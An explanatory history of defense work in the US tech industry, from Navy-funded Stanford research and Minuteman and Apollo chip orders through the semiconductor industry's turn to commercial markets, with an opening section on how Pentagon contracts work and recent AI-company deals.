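# Silicon Valley and the Military: Defense Work in the Tech Industry from the First Chip Makers to the AI Labs

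## What counts as defense work, and who decides whether a tech company does it?

Silicon Valley is the part of northern California, south of San Francisco, where much of the American semiconductor industry developed. People also use the name for the wider technology industry, including firms with headquarters elsewhere, such as Microsoft and Amazon. The US military was a customer before the region had its nickname. It paid for transistors and early microchips, later for software and cloud computing, and since about 2024 for large language models, the text-generating AI systems built by companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Some engineers and companies refused military work, while others sought it.

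Defense work means research, products or services that a company supplies to armed forces or military intelligence, directly or through another contractor. It includes everything from a missile's guidance computer to an army base's payroll software. It excludes sales to police and immigration authorities, although the same protests often concern both kinds of work.

The main American customer is the Department of Defense, also called the Pentagon after its headquarters. Since September 2025 the government has also called it the Department of War. President Donald Trump's executive order, *Restoring the United States Department of War* (2025), lets officials use that name as a secondary title in letters, speeches and ceremonies, but "Department of Defense" remains the name in statutes, which only Congress can change. In July 2026 the House voted 216 to 212 for a defense bill that would change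 the name in law, and a Senate committee approved a similar provision. In late October the Pentagon's spokesman was still urging Congress to keep the change in the final bill, as EconoTimes reported in *Sean Parnell Urges Congress to Put ‘Department of War’ Name Into Law*. Documents from these years may use either name.

### How military money reaches a company

The Pentagon publishes its larger awards every working day, and one day's list, the Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025), includes several different kinds of deal. Under a research contract, the government pays for work whose result is uncertain. The Navy hired Georgia Tech's research corporation to study quantum sensing and electromagnetic warfare for $14.2 million, agreeing to cover its costs plus a fixed fee, so the Navy bears the loss if the ideas fail. Procurement is the purchase of finished products.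 The Defense Logistics Agency ordered aircraft windshield panels from a plastics firm in Sylmar, California, for up to $12.1 million at a fixed price, so the firm bears the loss if the panels cost more to make than it expected. Congress funds research and procurement separately, as the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* sets out. The distinction matters when people argue that the military "built" an industry, because research money can create a technology, while procurement gives its makers a market.

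OpenAI appears on the same day's list with a prototype agreement. This is an "other transaction agreement", which is exempt from the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the standard rules for government purchases. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, described these agreements in *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025). Congress first allowed them in 1989, for research projects at the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and later extended them to the whole department and to prototypes and production. The two sides negotiate the terms from a "blank sheet of paper", which helps attract companies that find the standard rules slow, worry about their intellectual property or do not want to set up a special accounting system for one customer. If the prototype works, the Pentagon can often order production without a new competition. Its commitments under such agreements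 grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2016 to over $18 billion in fiscal 2024. GAO also warned that the flexibility can weaken oversight of costs. AI companies have a further reason to like these agreements, because they can negotiate limits on how the military may use their products.

The announcement valued OpenAI's agreement at $200 million, but OpenAI (2025) called that figure a ceiling, the most the government may spend. On the day of the award, the government had legally committed, or obligated, only $1,999,998, about one percent of the ceiling. Breaking Defense, in *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025), contrasted the deal, which was due to finish in about a year, with big Pentagon technology contracts that run for many years and guarantee only a small part of the advertised sum. The deal has since come to look more like those contracts. According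 to HigherGov, a database of federal awards, the obligated amount was still about $2.0 million at the end of March 2026, and the end date had moved to June 2027. OpenAI may earn military money by other routes, such as a small agreement with US Cyber Command, for which HigherGov lists the full $3.5 million as obligated. But the $200 million does not belong in a total of what the Pentagon has paid AI companies.

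The gap can run to billions. The Army's agreement with Microsoft for augmented-reality headsets had an original ceiling of $21.9 billion; by April 2025, after technical trouble and cuts to the program, GAO counted about $1.4 billion obligated. Jack Poulson of Tech Inquiry, a small nonprofit of tech workers, gave the clearest account of why the figures diverge. As Poulson (2020) explained in *Reports of a Silicon Valley/Military Divide Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, federal records hold three values for each contract: the obligated amount, the current value, which adds the options the government has already taken up, and the potential value, which adds every option it might take up. When the data are consistent, the three stand in this order:

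obligated ≤ current ≤ potential

The records for Microsoft's 2019 JEDI award, a contract for the Pentagon's cloud computing, listed zero dollars obligated and a potential value of $10 billion. The Pentagon's chief information officer put the guaranteed minimum at $1 million.

Software companies can also do defense work by licensing an existing commercial product for use on classified networks. The government must authorize the product for those networks. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 Anthropic's Claude was the only large language model with that authorization at the Pentagon.

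### Subcontracts and the final use

Much of this money passes through a large contractor, which signs one contract with the Pentagon and another with the technology company. The Intercept (2018) reported that Google's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone video, ran through ECS Federal, a technology staffing company in Virginia. Poulson told Marketplace that the federal procurement records for the work do not mention Google. According to Poulson, in *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records*, the public entries for about $200 million in AI surveillance contracts, including one with ECS Federal, have since been deleted, and a defense official cited national security exceptions to justify the deletion. Any count of the industry's defense work from public data is therefore likely to be too low.

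A subcontract can also hide the customer from the supplier. The intermediary deals with the soldiers and analysts who use the product, while the supplier knows only what the intermediary passes on and what its own systems record, and secrecy rules may block both sources. *The Cost of Conscience* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) describes how Claude reached the Pentagon through Anthropic's partnership with the data-analysis company Palantir. After US special operations forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that they had used Claude. According to Scientific American, an Anthropic executive then asked Palantir whether this was true.

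*Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (Axios, 2026) reports an unnamed official's claim that Anthropic asked its reseller how the military had used Claude, and that the question implied disapproval of the raid. Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with the Pentagon, or with partners beyond routine technical matters. An unnamed source told Fox News, for *AI tool Claude helped capture Venezuelan dictator Maduro in US military raid*, that Anthropic could see both classified and unclassified use. Both sources spoke during a contract dispute, so neither deserves much trust on its own. If the official is right, Anthropic had to ask its reseller what the military had done with its model, whereas the Fox source's account would mean it had an unusually clear view for a supplier in its position.

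### One product, two uses

A dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. Nvidia's graphics processors, which draw the images in video games and also do the arithmetic for AI, are a clear example. Poulson told Marketplace that they do the computing on many military drones, and that Pentagon agencies had bought Nvidia's DGX machines, small supercomputers that cost several hundred thousand dollars each. He studied the contracts and found that the buyers included the Army, the Navy, the Air Force and the Department of Veterans Affairs, a civilian agency. Some of the sales went through intermediaries such as a division of General Dynamics, an arms maker. Nvidia's chips could end up in a weapon without the company designing one or dealing directly with the military.

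Military and civilian uses are even harder to separate with a language model, because the customer chooses the task with each request. OpenAI described its Pentagon pilot as a way to improve health care for service members and their families, make sense of purchasing data and support cyber defense. The Pentagon's notice for the same award referred to "warfighting and enterprise domains". Both descriptions can be accurate, since a model that summarizes maintenance records can also summarize intelligence reports. Unlike most chip makers, the developer has a usage policy, its published rules on what customers may do with the product. An OpenAI official told Breaking Defense in 2025 that the company's policy barred use of its models to develop or use weapons. That rule covers a model that steers a missile, but it does not obviously cover one that summarizes reports for the officer who picks the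 target.

### Who has a say

Founders and chief executives decide first. They choose whether to bid for contracts, and they write the usage policy and set red lines, the uses they will not permit whatever the customer offers. They can move fast. Fortune (2026) reported that on a Friday afternoon in February 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that an agreement with the Pentagon was emerging, and that he announced it publicly a few hours later.

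A board of directors can overrule a chief executive or, as a last resort, replace one. Investors elect the board, can put proposals to a usually advisory shareholder vote, and can sell their shares. Venture capital firms have more direct power over a young company because they often hold board seats and can decline to fund the next round. Outside shareholders have much less power at Meta or at Google's parent, Alphabet, where the founders own special shares with extra votes.

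Employees have no formal vote on whether their company does defense work, but they can influence the decision by resigning, stopping work or creating bad publicity, or by threatening to. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven and several resigned, and the company chose not to renew the contract. After Google signed a new Pentagon AI deal in 2026, Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, judged that employees had limited leverage. Some officials think they should have none. Michael Brown, who directed the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, said in 2019 that the place to act on worries about weapons was "at the ballot box".

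As a buyer, the government chooses suppliers, sets terms and can leave. In *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (Axios, February 2026), a Pentagon official said that "everything's on the table" with Anthropic, including ending the relationship. The official also said the Pentagon would first need "an orderly replacement", which shows that a supplier gains bargaining power when the customer depends on it. As a regulator, the government has powers that no private customer has. It grants security clearances and certifications, controls exports, and can declare a company a supply chain risk, a formal finding that bars its products from covered government work. Under the Defense Production Act, it can also require firms to put its orders ahead of others.

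These powers make it harder to tell who refused what. When Google dropped out of the competition for JEDI, it cited both possible conflicts with its AI principles and certifications it lacked. Poulson suspected that the company mainly wanted to avoid an embarrassing loss to Amazon or Microsoft.

Sometimes nobody at a tech company decides whether to do defense work. Poulson searched federal awards from 2016 to mid-2020 and counted 6,860 that involved Microsoft products sold through other firms, with Dell and CDW among the main resellers. The buyers included civilian agencies, and a few of the awards merely mentioned Microsoft. Most of the 6,860 were for ordinary software rather than cloud services, and no executive weighs that sort of sale as a moral question.

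### The default stance

An industry's default stance on defense work consists of what its companies do when nobody objects and which choice people think needs a justification, taking the work or turning it down. These two things don't always match, and people can be wrong about either one. An engineer may be sure that most firms refuse military contracts in a year when most of them hold one.

Project Maven shows how far they can diverge. In conduct, Google took the work. But its government sales team arranged that neither side would issue a press release without the other's consent, and in an email that The Intercept (2018) obtained, a member of the team warned that the project "will eventually get out" and suggested that Google announce it first. This caution suggests that the team expected to have to justify the work, although a wish to keep information from competitors or adversaries would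 explain some of it. After Google withdrew, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's highest-ranking officer, and several corporate executives thought Google had to justify refusing the work. They attacked the decision, and some used the word "treasonous".

Two accounts of the industry's past give different answers about which of these reactions is the natural one. The first holds that the Pentagon built Silicon Valley, since military money paid for the early laboratories and bought the early chips, and the consumer companies grew on that foundation. If so, a company that turns down a defense contract is breaking with custom. The second holds that the Valley keeps away from war, since its founders and engineers made their fortunes and their culture in civilian markets and regard the military as an outsider among their customers. If so, a company that signs a defense contract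 is breaking with custom. Contract records and surveys can test both accounts.

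## How much of early Silicon Valley did the military pay for?

Military money reached the Santa Clara Valley, the orchard country around Stanford University, about a decade before the chip makers did, and it first paid for research on radio and radar. Frederick Terman, a Stanford professor of electrical engineering, spent much of the Second World War at Harvard, running a secret laboratory of more than 800 people who designed radar jammers. He expected the federal government to keep paying for university research after the war, and in 1946 he returned to Stanford as dean of engineering with a plan to win some of that money.

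Two men from the Navy's new research office visited Terman's laboratory within a month or two, according to Invention & Technology's *The Rise Of Silicon Valley*. Terman got a contract worth $225,000 a year for basic research in chemistry, physics and electrical engineering. The chemistry project produced little, but the physics project led to a Nobel Prize for Felix Bloch. When the Korean War began in 1950, the Navy asked for applied work as well. Terman got the university's consent within two weeks, and the new contract was worth $450,000 a year. The Navy and the instrument maker Hewlett-Packard paid for a building for the work, the Applied Electronics Laboratory, which student protesters occupied in 1969. Its researchers built prototypes of electronic devices and then worked with the firms that would manufacture them.

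Terman was already steering students into local firms before the war. In 1937 he encouraged two of them, William Hewlett and David Packard, to start a business around an audio oscillator, a test instrument with no particular military purpose. He sent another student, Edward Ginzton, to work on a new microwave tube called the klystron, and Ginzton later became president of the company that made it. In 1957 Terman arranged the start-up financing for Watkins-Johnson, a maker of tubes for electronic reconnaissance, and he sat on its board for more than two decades. The Navy gave Terman far more research and far more graduates to pass on to companies.

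### Varian's tubes and Lockheed's missiles

The klystron generates and amplifies microwaves, the short radio waves that radar uses. The brothers Russell and Sigurd Varian developed it at Stanford in the late 1930s because they wanted a way to detect and guide aircraft. The university gave them laboratory space and $100 a year in materials in return for half of any patents. In 1948 they founded Varian Associates to make the tubes. According to *Cold War Armory* (Heinrich, 2002), a history of military contracting in the region, the company's first major contract came that year from a government weapons laboratory, for klystrons to use in atomic bomb fuses. In 1951 Varian became the first tenant of what is now Stanford Research Park, and a $1.5 million Pentagon loan paid for its laboratory there.

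Varian also sold scientific instruments, and physicists bought its klystrons for particle accelerators. But the armed forces still accounted for 65 percent of its sales in 1963, when Defense Secretary Robert McNamara cut purchases of microwave tubes. Varian lost $1 million the following year. Heinrich concludes that microwave electronics, the valley's first high-technology industry, owed its existence to defense contracts and military-sponsored research. The evidence for this industry is strong.

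The missile makers were much bigger. In January 1956 Lockheed, an aircraft manufacturer based near Los Angeles, moved its missile division to a 275-acre site in Sunnyvale, a few miles from Stanford. The company wanted to hire Stanford's engineering graduates and use its professors as consultants, and it paid half the salary of the university's new head of aeronautical engineering. The division grew from 200 employees in 1956 to 25,000 in 1964, and it became the valley's largest industrial employer for the rest of the Cold War. Most of those employees worked on satellites or on Polaris, a submarine-launched nuclear missile. Polaris alone brought in $3.5 billion through 1967, or roughly $320 million a year over eleven years, about 700 times Terman's Korean War contract. Some of that money went to subcontractors, including firms outside California.

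Besides wages, Lockheed brought the region experience in building clean rooms, which are sealed halls with filtered air. Its engineers found that tiny particles floating in zero gravity could wreck a satellite's instruments, so in the 1960s the company built one of the largest clean rooms in the world. The contractor, Rudolph and Sletten, later became one of the valley's main builders of high-technology plants. By the 1970s the biggest users of clean rooms were chip makers, who also had trouble with dust.

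### Why the Air Force would pay more than anyone else

Silicon Valley later became famous for semiconductors, materials such as silicon and germanium whose electrical behavior engineers can control. Their first major use was the transistor, a small device that switches or amplifies a current. Three physicists at Bell Telephone Laboratories invented it in 1947, and the company funded the work to get better equipment for telephone exchanges. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988), a RAND Corporation paper on the government and microelectronics, reports that Bell told the military only a week before the public announcement because it feared officers would classify the device. The Army then paid to develop it, and by 1953 its Signal Corps was funding half of Bell's transistor work, according to the National Academies.

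The armed forces cared so much because their existing equipment kept breaking. It ran on vacuum tubes, which were bulky, fragile and hot. A 1952 study found that tube problems kept 60 percent of the Navy's electronic equipment from working satisfactorily. Aircraft were also carrying ever more electronics. *Integrated Circuits Come of Age*, a booklet from the Air Force's development agency, Air Force Systems Command, reports that the B-58 bomber had twelve times as many active components as the wartime B-17, and that complex airborne equipment sometimes ran for only minutes between failures.

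Simple arithmetic explains why more parts meant more breakdowns. Suppose that a machine needs every one of its *n* parts, that the parts fail independently, and that each has a probability *p* of lasting through a mission. The chance that the whole machine lasts is then

*p*ⁿ

If each part has a 99.9 percent chance of lasting through a mission, a machine with 1,000 parts will complete the mission 37 percent of the time, and a machine with 5,000 parts less than 1 percent of the time. Better parts improve those odds, and so does replacing many parts and their soldered connections with a single part.

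A missile's components had to be reliable, because nobody can repair a missile in flight, and one that sits in its silo for years has to work the first time. An airline or a radio maker could send a technician to replace a dead component. Weight also mattered. Robert Noyce, who ran the semiconductor division of Fairchild Camera and Instrument, pointed out in a 1964 article on military uses of the chip that some missions needed a ton of fuel for every pound of payload. On a satellite, he argued, an expensive chip was cheaper than ordinary circuits once the customer counted launch, repair and spare parts.

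This made the military willing to pay for silicon. Germanium transistors were cheaper and good enough for portable radios, but silicon worked over a wider range of temperatures. Langlois and Steinmueller (1999), in *The Evolution of Competitive Advantage in the Worldwide Semiconductor Industry, 1947-1996*, report that in 1957 a silicon transistor cost $17.81 on average and a germanium one $1.85. By 1965, after makers had learned to produce silicon transistors in bulk, the silicon price had fallen to 86 cents. They also report that between 1955 and 1959 the military paid four times the civilian price for transistors. Slomovic, drawing on the economist Richard Levin, puts the military price for semiconductor devices at about double the civilian price over the same period. The two figures may differ because "devices" includes parts simpler than transistors. Some of the premium reflects the military's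 preference for silicon, which cost more.

### Fairchild and the Minuteman order

In 1957 eight scientists and engineers, including Noyce, left a laboratory that William Shockley, one of the transistor's inventors, had opened near Stanford. They raised $1.38 million from Fairchild Camera and Instrument, an East Coast company, and set up Fairchild Semiconductor. Laws (2017), in the Computer History Museum's *Fairchild Semiconductor*, says the founders saw an opportunity for a new kind of silicon transistor in military aerospace equipment. Their funding was private, but they planned to earn it back from defense contractors.

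Fairchild's first contract, in October 1957, came from IBM's government division, which was replacing the vacuum tubes in a strategic bomber's electronics with transistors. In 1958 the Air Force decided to use semiconductors in Minuteman, its new intercontinental nuclear missile, and Fairchild won a $1.5 million order for transistors. Fairchild overhauled its manufacturing to meet the Air Force's strict reliability requirements, and the reputation it earned helped it sell to civilian customers in the 1960s.

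Jean Hoerni, another of the eight, then devised the planar process, in which a flat layer of glass protects the surface of the silicon. The glass made transistors more reliable and let workers make many at once on one slice of silicon instead of cutting and wiring each by hand. Heinrich writes that profits from the Minuteman contracts financed this work. Nobody can trace the money exactly, because a company's profits mix with its investors' money, and a $1.5 million order is not $1.5 million of profit. Still, the order was larger than the founders' original stake, so it plausibly kept the laboratory going. The planar process made obsolete most of the transistor production lines that the military had paid other companies to build.

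### Who paid for the invention of the chip?

An integrated circuit, or chip, puts several transistors and other circuit parts on one piece of semiconductor. In the 1950s the armed forces badly wanted something like it, but they spent heavily on other ideas. Between 1957 and 1963 the Army put $26 million into Micromodules, small standard units that still contained separate parts. The Navy backed circuits made of thin films. The Air Force pursued "molecular electronics", in which a block of solid material would do the job of a whole circuit without any recognizable parts inside. Slomovic observes that the integrated circuit fitted none of these programs.

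Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated a working integrated circuit in the late summer of 1958, without government funding. Noyce filed a patent in July 1959 for his own version, which used the planar process. He proposed laying aluminum over Hoerni's glass to connect the components underneath, which made it possible to mass-produce the chip. Fairchild also funded almost all of its own research, since it generally avoided military research money.

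In the foreword to *Integrated Circuits Come of Age*, the Air Force commander instead credits the birth of the technology to wise Pentagon policy and Air Force management, with a spirited response from industry. His research agency had funded the work it was describing, and Kilby's history contradicts its account of the invention. The agency has a better case for its role in what followed, because after Kilby's demonstration the Air Force gave Texas Instruments $1.15 million to design and build silicon circuits for particular jobs. Noyce also gave the military partial credit in his article. He estimated that an initial $2 million of government spending had grown into about $100 million of research, but said that companies had paid for much more of the progress than the government had.

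In *Federal policy and the development of semiconductors, computer hardware, and computer software*, Mowery suggests that the prospect of large military orders worked like a prize, leading Texas Instruments to spend its own money on a device that met military needs. The military therefore mostly did not fund the invention of the integrated circuit, but its known demand for such a device was a reason to invent one.

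### Who bought the first chips?

Commercial buyers were wary of the integrated circuit when it was new. IBM, the largest private customer of every major semiconductor company in 1960, decided against using integrated circuits in its new 360 series of computers. In 1962 NASA, the civilian space agency, chose them for the computer that would guide the Apollo spacecraft to the moon, and the Air Force soon chose them for the guidance system of an improved missile, the Minuteman II.

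Each Apollo computer used about 4,000 chips, all of one simple type, and Fairchild was the main supplier. The Computer History Museum's *1962* puts the total at 200,000 chips, at $20 to $30 each, or $4 million to $6 million in all. Noyce reported in 1964 that the chips in the Apollo computer had run for a combined 19 million hours, or more than six months for each of 4,000 chips, with two failures, one caused by moving the machine. Texas Instruments won the contract to design special circuits for the Minuteman II missile. *1962* counts 22 of these circuits, while another Computer History Museum page counts 13. By 1965 the missile had overtaken Apollo as the largest single user of chips. BusinessWeek's *A tiny chip brings a big payoff* (1965) reported that a division of North American Aviation ordered $16 million worth in April of that year. The company's Autonetics division built the Minuteman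 guidance system.

In 1971 the economist John Tilton estimated the government's share of the market, and Levin reprinted the figures in 1982. "Government" includes the Pentagon, NASA, the Atomic Energy Commission, the CIA and the aviation regulator. The last column, also from Levin, covers all semiconductors.

| Year | All US integrated circuit sales ($ million) | Sales to government ($ million) | Government share of integrated circuits | Government share of all semiconductors |
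|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 100% | 39% |
| 1963 | 16 | 15 | 94% | 35% |
| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 85% | 28% |
| 1965 | 79 | 57 | 72% | 28% |
| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 53% | 27% |
| 1967 | 228 | 98 | 43% | 27% |
| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 37% | 25% |

The 1963 share was 94 percent, or $15 million out of $16 million, and History of Computer Communications' *The Integrated Circuit* gives the same percentage in its copy of Levin's table. Some popular accounts give 85 percent for 1963, including one that a reader copied into an internet forum thread, *Elon Musk's Martian Fantasy*. That account also gives 85 percent for 1964, so its author probably entered the 1964 figure twice.

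The table's figures for the other years are less certain than they look. For 1964, Noyce expected military and space customers to take over 95 percent of chips, Tilton estimated 85 percent, and Electronics World (1965), a trade magazine that used industry figures, put the military share at about 65 percent. For 1965, another series that Mowery reprints puts the government share at 55 percent instead of 72. The sources may have differed in how they classified chips that private contractors bought for military systems. In all of them, the government bought nearly everything at first and its share then dropped quickly.

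Its spending did not drop. Between 1965 and 1968 government purchases went from $57 million to $115 million, which is 2.02 times as much. Total sales went from $79 million to $312 million, or 3.95 times as much. The government's share therefore changed by a factor of

2.02 ÷ 3.95 = 0.51

and half of 72 percent is roughly the 37 percent in the table. The government doubled its purchases while the market quadrupled. Noyce did not foresee how fast this would happen. In 1964 he thought military and space customers might still be taking 55 percent of chips in 1970, and by Tilton's figures they had fallen below that share in 1966.

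The early chip market was also very small. In 1963 the government spent $15 million on integrated circuits, out of $211 million on semiconductors of all kinds, most of them ordinary transistors and similar parts. Its share of the whole semiconductor market peaked at 48 percent in 1960, when it spent $258 million.

Military orders helped bring in commercial buyers by lowering costs. Tilton found that each time the industry doubled its total output to date, the cost of making a device fell by 20 to 30 percent. After ten doublings, a chip would cost between 3 and 11 percent of what it cost at first. Quoted prices fell about that fast. Many early chips cost more than $100, according to Electronics World. In 1964 Noyce quoted $1.50 to $1.75 per transistor on large orders, or about $20 for a chip with twelve transistors. That May the trade magazine Electronics (1964) asked whether a price war had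 broken out. By November 1965 an industrial customer could buy a flip-flop, a circuit that stores a single bit, for a dollar. These prices are for different chips sold in different quantities, so they show only the direction and rough scale of the fall.

The table covers the military's place in the whole American chip industry, and not all of this money went to California. Texas Instruments, which had the big Minuteman II design contract, was based in Texas, and Motorola and Westinghouse, two of the other large suppliers, were also based outside the valley. Electronics World reported that Texas Instruments and Fairchild together held half the market in 1964. Fairchild's Apollo business brought chip money to the valley, as did the Minuteman II orders of several firms started by its former employees, such as Signetics.

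### What historians still argue about

In 1963 the government was buying 94 percent of the country's integrated circuits. A venture capitalist who had worked in the valley since that year told the New York Times in 2000, "I don't think government ever had a role in it." Heinrich quotes this remark as an example of the belief he wants to correct. He and Stuart Leslie, in an essay subtitled "The Military and the Making of Silicon Valley", both put military demand near the center of the region's history. Leslie concentrated on Pentagon research money at Stanford and on the firms of the 1950s. Heinrich adds that military customers wanted small runs of custom equipment, so their suppliers became good at quick redesign and at dividing work among specialists. Later writers admired these habits and credited them to commercial markets. Heinrich also warns against treating the region as just a byproduct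 of the Cold War.

Christophe Lécuyer's *Making Silicon Valley* gives more weight to the skills of local engineers and manufacturers. Much of the evidence supports both sides. Lécuyer also showed how far Fairchild improved its manufacturing to satisfy the Minuteman program. The Air Force set the standard and paid for the work, but other firms with military contracts did not invent the planar process. A large order can reward skill and may speed up learning, but people in the factory still have to work out why the transistors are failing.

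A third group of explanations stresses the university and venture capital. Stanford clearly mattered to the microwave tube industry and to Lockheed's choice of site. It mattered less to semiconductors, where the university sometimes learned from industry. Stanford sent a young professor, James Gibbons, to Shockley's company to learn how to make silicon devices and bring the techniques back. Venture capital hardly existed on the West Coast in 1957, so Fairchild's founders had to find their backer in the East. Arthur Rock, the financier who helped them, later formed one of the first West Coast venture firms. Venture investors did a great deal for the companies that came after Fairchild, but they arrived too late to explain the start of the industry.

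The military's purchases may have mattered more than its research funding. In 1959 Western Electric (Bell's manufacturing arm) and eight old vacuum-tube companies received 78 percent of the government's research money for semiconductors. Newer firms received only 22 percent but made 69 percent of the industry's sales to the military. The Pentagon was willing to buy from a company with no track record if its transistors worked. Those orders could sustain a young firm like Fairchild, whereas European defense ministries gave most of their orders to established suppliers.

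The disagreement depends on what would have happened without those orders, and other countries offer a rough comparison. Japanese firms had little military business, but they sold so many transistors for portable radios that Japan exported more semiconductors than it imported until 1968. They stayed with germanium, though, and fell behind when the industry moved to silicon. Langlois and Steinmueller think that American firms without military revenue would probably have developed at about the same pace as Japanese and European firms, and in similar directions. On that view, California would still have had an electronics industry, but it would have reached silicon and the integrated circuit later, and might not have led the world in either.

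## Why did chip makers move away from the Pentagon, and how did it come back?

In 1963, when the government was still buying nearly every chip that American firms made, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara began to cut military spending on electronics. He wanted the armed forces to hold smaller stocks of parts, and he was changing how they bought, with tighter budgets, more competition and fewer sole-source contracts, which go to a single supplier without bidding. Santa Clara Valley companies that depended on military orders had to think about other customers.

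Varian, the microwave tube maker, sought civilian business after its 1964 loss. Its president, Edward Ginzton, bought companies until Varian was making medical instruments and chip-making equipment as well as tubes. By 1966 the military accounted for 46 percent of its sales, down from 65 percent three years earlier, and the company expected 25 percent by 1971. But semiconductors were replacing microwave tubes in low-power civilian equipment, and the new businesses did badly. After another large loss in 1971, Ginzton's successors went back to the Pentagon with night-vision equipment and amplifiers for warships. Military orders climbed back to 60 percent of sales, according to Heinrich.

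Fairchild had better prospects, because it was learning to make silicon devices very cheaply. As Lécuyer (1999) recounts in *Silicon for industry*, it led the silicon industry's move from military to commercial markets and had to create much of the commercial demand itself. It hired engineers from computer and consumer-electronics firms, who designed components and worked out how potential customers could use them. It copied mass-production methods from the car and electrical industries and moved assembly work to Asia, opening a plant in Hong Kong in 1963.

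Fairchild was slower with the integrated circuit. *From tubes to chips*, the economist Kenneth Flamm's 2006 review in *Issues in Science and Technology* of Lécuyer's later book, describes how the company caught up. Fairchild did not make chips in volume until 1964, when some of its former engineers were already selling their own designs at a new company, Signetics. Fairchild copied those designs and sold them at half Signetics's price, which was less than they cost Fairchild to make. It expected its costs to fall below that price eventually and the low price to attract commercial buyers. Both happened, and Signetics suffered. This was probably part of the price war that the trade press was asking about that spring.

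According to Flamm's summary, Lécuyer attributes the new direction at both Varian and Fairchild to McNamara's cuts. That explanation fits Varian better than Fairchild. By Tilton's figures, government purchases of integrated circuits rose every year from 1962 to 1968, so the cuts never shrank the market for chips. They may have made the Pentagon look less dependable to Fairchild, which also sold it transistors. But Fairchild would have had a reason to pursue commercial buyers anyway once its prices were low enough to interest them.

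### Noyce's rule on research money

Robert Noyce was happy to sell chips to the military, but he did not want it to fund his research. By his own recollection, military funds never made up more than 4 percent of Fairchild's research and development budget. That is consistent with the wider industry pattern, in which the newer semiconductor firms of the late 1950s won a much larger share of the military's orders than of its research money.

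One of his reasons was that a company could lose exclusive rights to what it invented on a government research contract. In the 1960s NASA began claiming patents on such inventions and licensing them to other contractors, and other federal agencies later did the same. Fairchild's lead depended on its manufacturing methods, and a research contract could have let a rival use them.

Noyce's other reason was that the government would supervise the work. He complained of reviewers who were "not capable of critiquing the work". He thought very few people anywhere were good enough to direct research, and that those people were rarely career Army officers.

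These are business reasons, not objections to weapons. Fairchild made an exception to the rule in the late 1960s, when it used Pentagon research money to develop chips for Poseidon, a submarine-launched nuclear missile. The chips had to survive the burst of radiation from a nuclear explosion, which can disable ordinary electronics.

Noyce took his rule with him to Intel, which he and Gordon Moore founded in 1968. An Intel team invented its microprocessor, a programmable computer on a single chip, in 1971 for a Japanese calculator company, and the Pentagon paid nothing toward it. But Intel also sold to the military, and it does not seem to have disapproved of weapons. In 1980 Moore gave Sandia National Laboratories, a government weapons laboratory, a free license to the design of Intel's 8080 microprocessor. Sandia made a radiation-resistant version, which went into the guidance system of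 the Pershing II missile and the electronics of the F-18 fighter.

### A tenth of the market

Census Bureau figures, which Heinrich reprints, cover shipments of all American semiconductors, including transistors as well as chips.

| Year | All US shipments ($ million) | Defense shipments ($ million) | Defense share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | 1,074 | 297 | 27.7% |
| 1968 | 1,189 | 274 | 23.0% |
| 1969 | 1,457 | 247 | 17.0% |
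| 1970 | 1,337 | 275 | 20.6% |
| 1971 | 1,519 | 193 | 12.7% |
| 1972 | 1,912 | 228 | 11.9% |
| 1973 | 3,458 | 201 | 5.8% |
| 1974 | 3,916 | 344 | 8.8% |
| 1975 | 3,001 | 239 | 8.0% |
| 1976 | 4,968 | 480 | 9.7% |
| 1977 | 4,583 | 536 | 11.7% |

Defense sales of semiconductors were 1.8 times as large in 1977 as in 1967, while total sales were 4.3 times as large. Consumer prices rose by about 80 percent over those ten years, so after inflation the military spent roughly the same amount on semiconductors in 1977 as in 1967. It bought noticeably less in between, and in 1971 its purchases were a third below their 1967 level. But its share of sales shrank mostly because the industry found other customers. The market for memory chips alone grew from $15 million in 1971 to more than a billion dollars by 1980.

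Memory chips also made the military a less attractive customer. Each new generation cost far more to develop, and a manufacturer could recover the cost only by making at least 100,000 identical units. The armed forces wanted small numbers of special parts. Their joint standards required suppliers to make high-reliability chips in American plants under strict quality checks, while commercial makers were sending assembly work to Asia. Approval was also slow. Intel released its 8086 microprocessor in June 1978 and the military version two years later, when it was already shipping the next model to commercial customers.

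The Pentagon set the direction of the semiconductor industry in the 1950s, but by the 1970s it was mostly buying toughened versions of commercial chips. That saved it billions of dollars in development costs. In 1983, however, Edith Martin, one of its senior research officials, told Congress that defense systems needed custom parts because commercial technology was no longer adequate.

The military's share of sales varied by company. In 1978 military and aerospace contractors bought 12 percent of the industry's integrated circuits by value. They accounted for 30 percent of sales at Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), 15 percent at National Semiconductor and only 9 percent at Fairchild, which had started out on bomber and missile orders.

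In 1991, during the Gulf War, AMD was the Pentagon's fifth-largest direct supplier of integrated circuits, but it did not want the public to think of it as a military supplier. Antiwar protesters were targeting Lockheed and other contractors, and an AMD spokesperson worried about publicity that would make the company "look like a major player in the military-industrial complex". A company can be an important supplier to the Pentagon even if the Pentagon is one of its minor customers, and its employees will mostly notice how few of their customers are military. Chip firms could therefore come to seem like civilian businesses without anyone there deciding to give up military work.

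### The region kept its missiles

Other local industries kept doing defense work after the chip makers moved away from it. At the height of Ronald Reagan's military buildup in the 1980s, Santa Clara County took in almost $5 billion a year in military contracts, the third most of any American county. In 1990 Lockheed's missile and space company had 20,000 employees there and $5.1 billion in defense sales. Ford Aerospace, which built military communications satellites, had 7,000 employees, and FMC, which made the Army's Bradley fighting vehicle, had 4,000. Heinrich estimates that defense-dependent firms employed as much as a quarter of the region's workforce and brought in about 30 percent of its manufacturing revenue.

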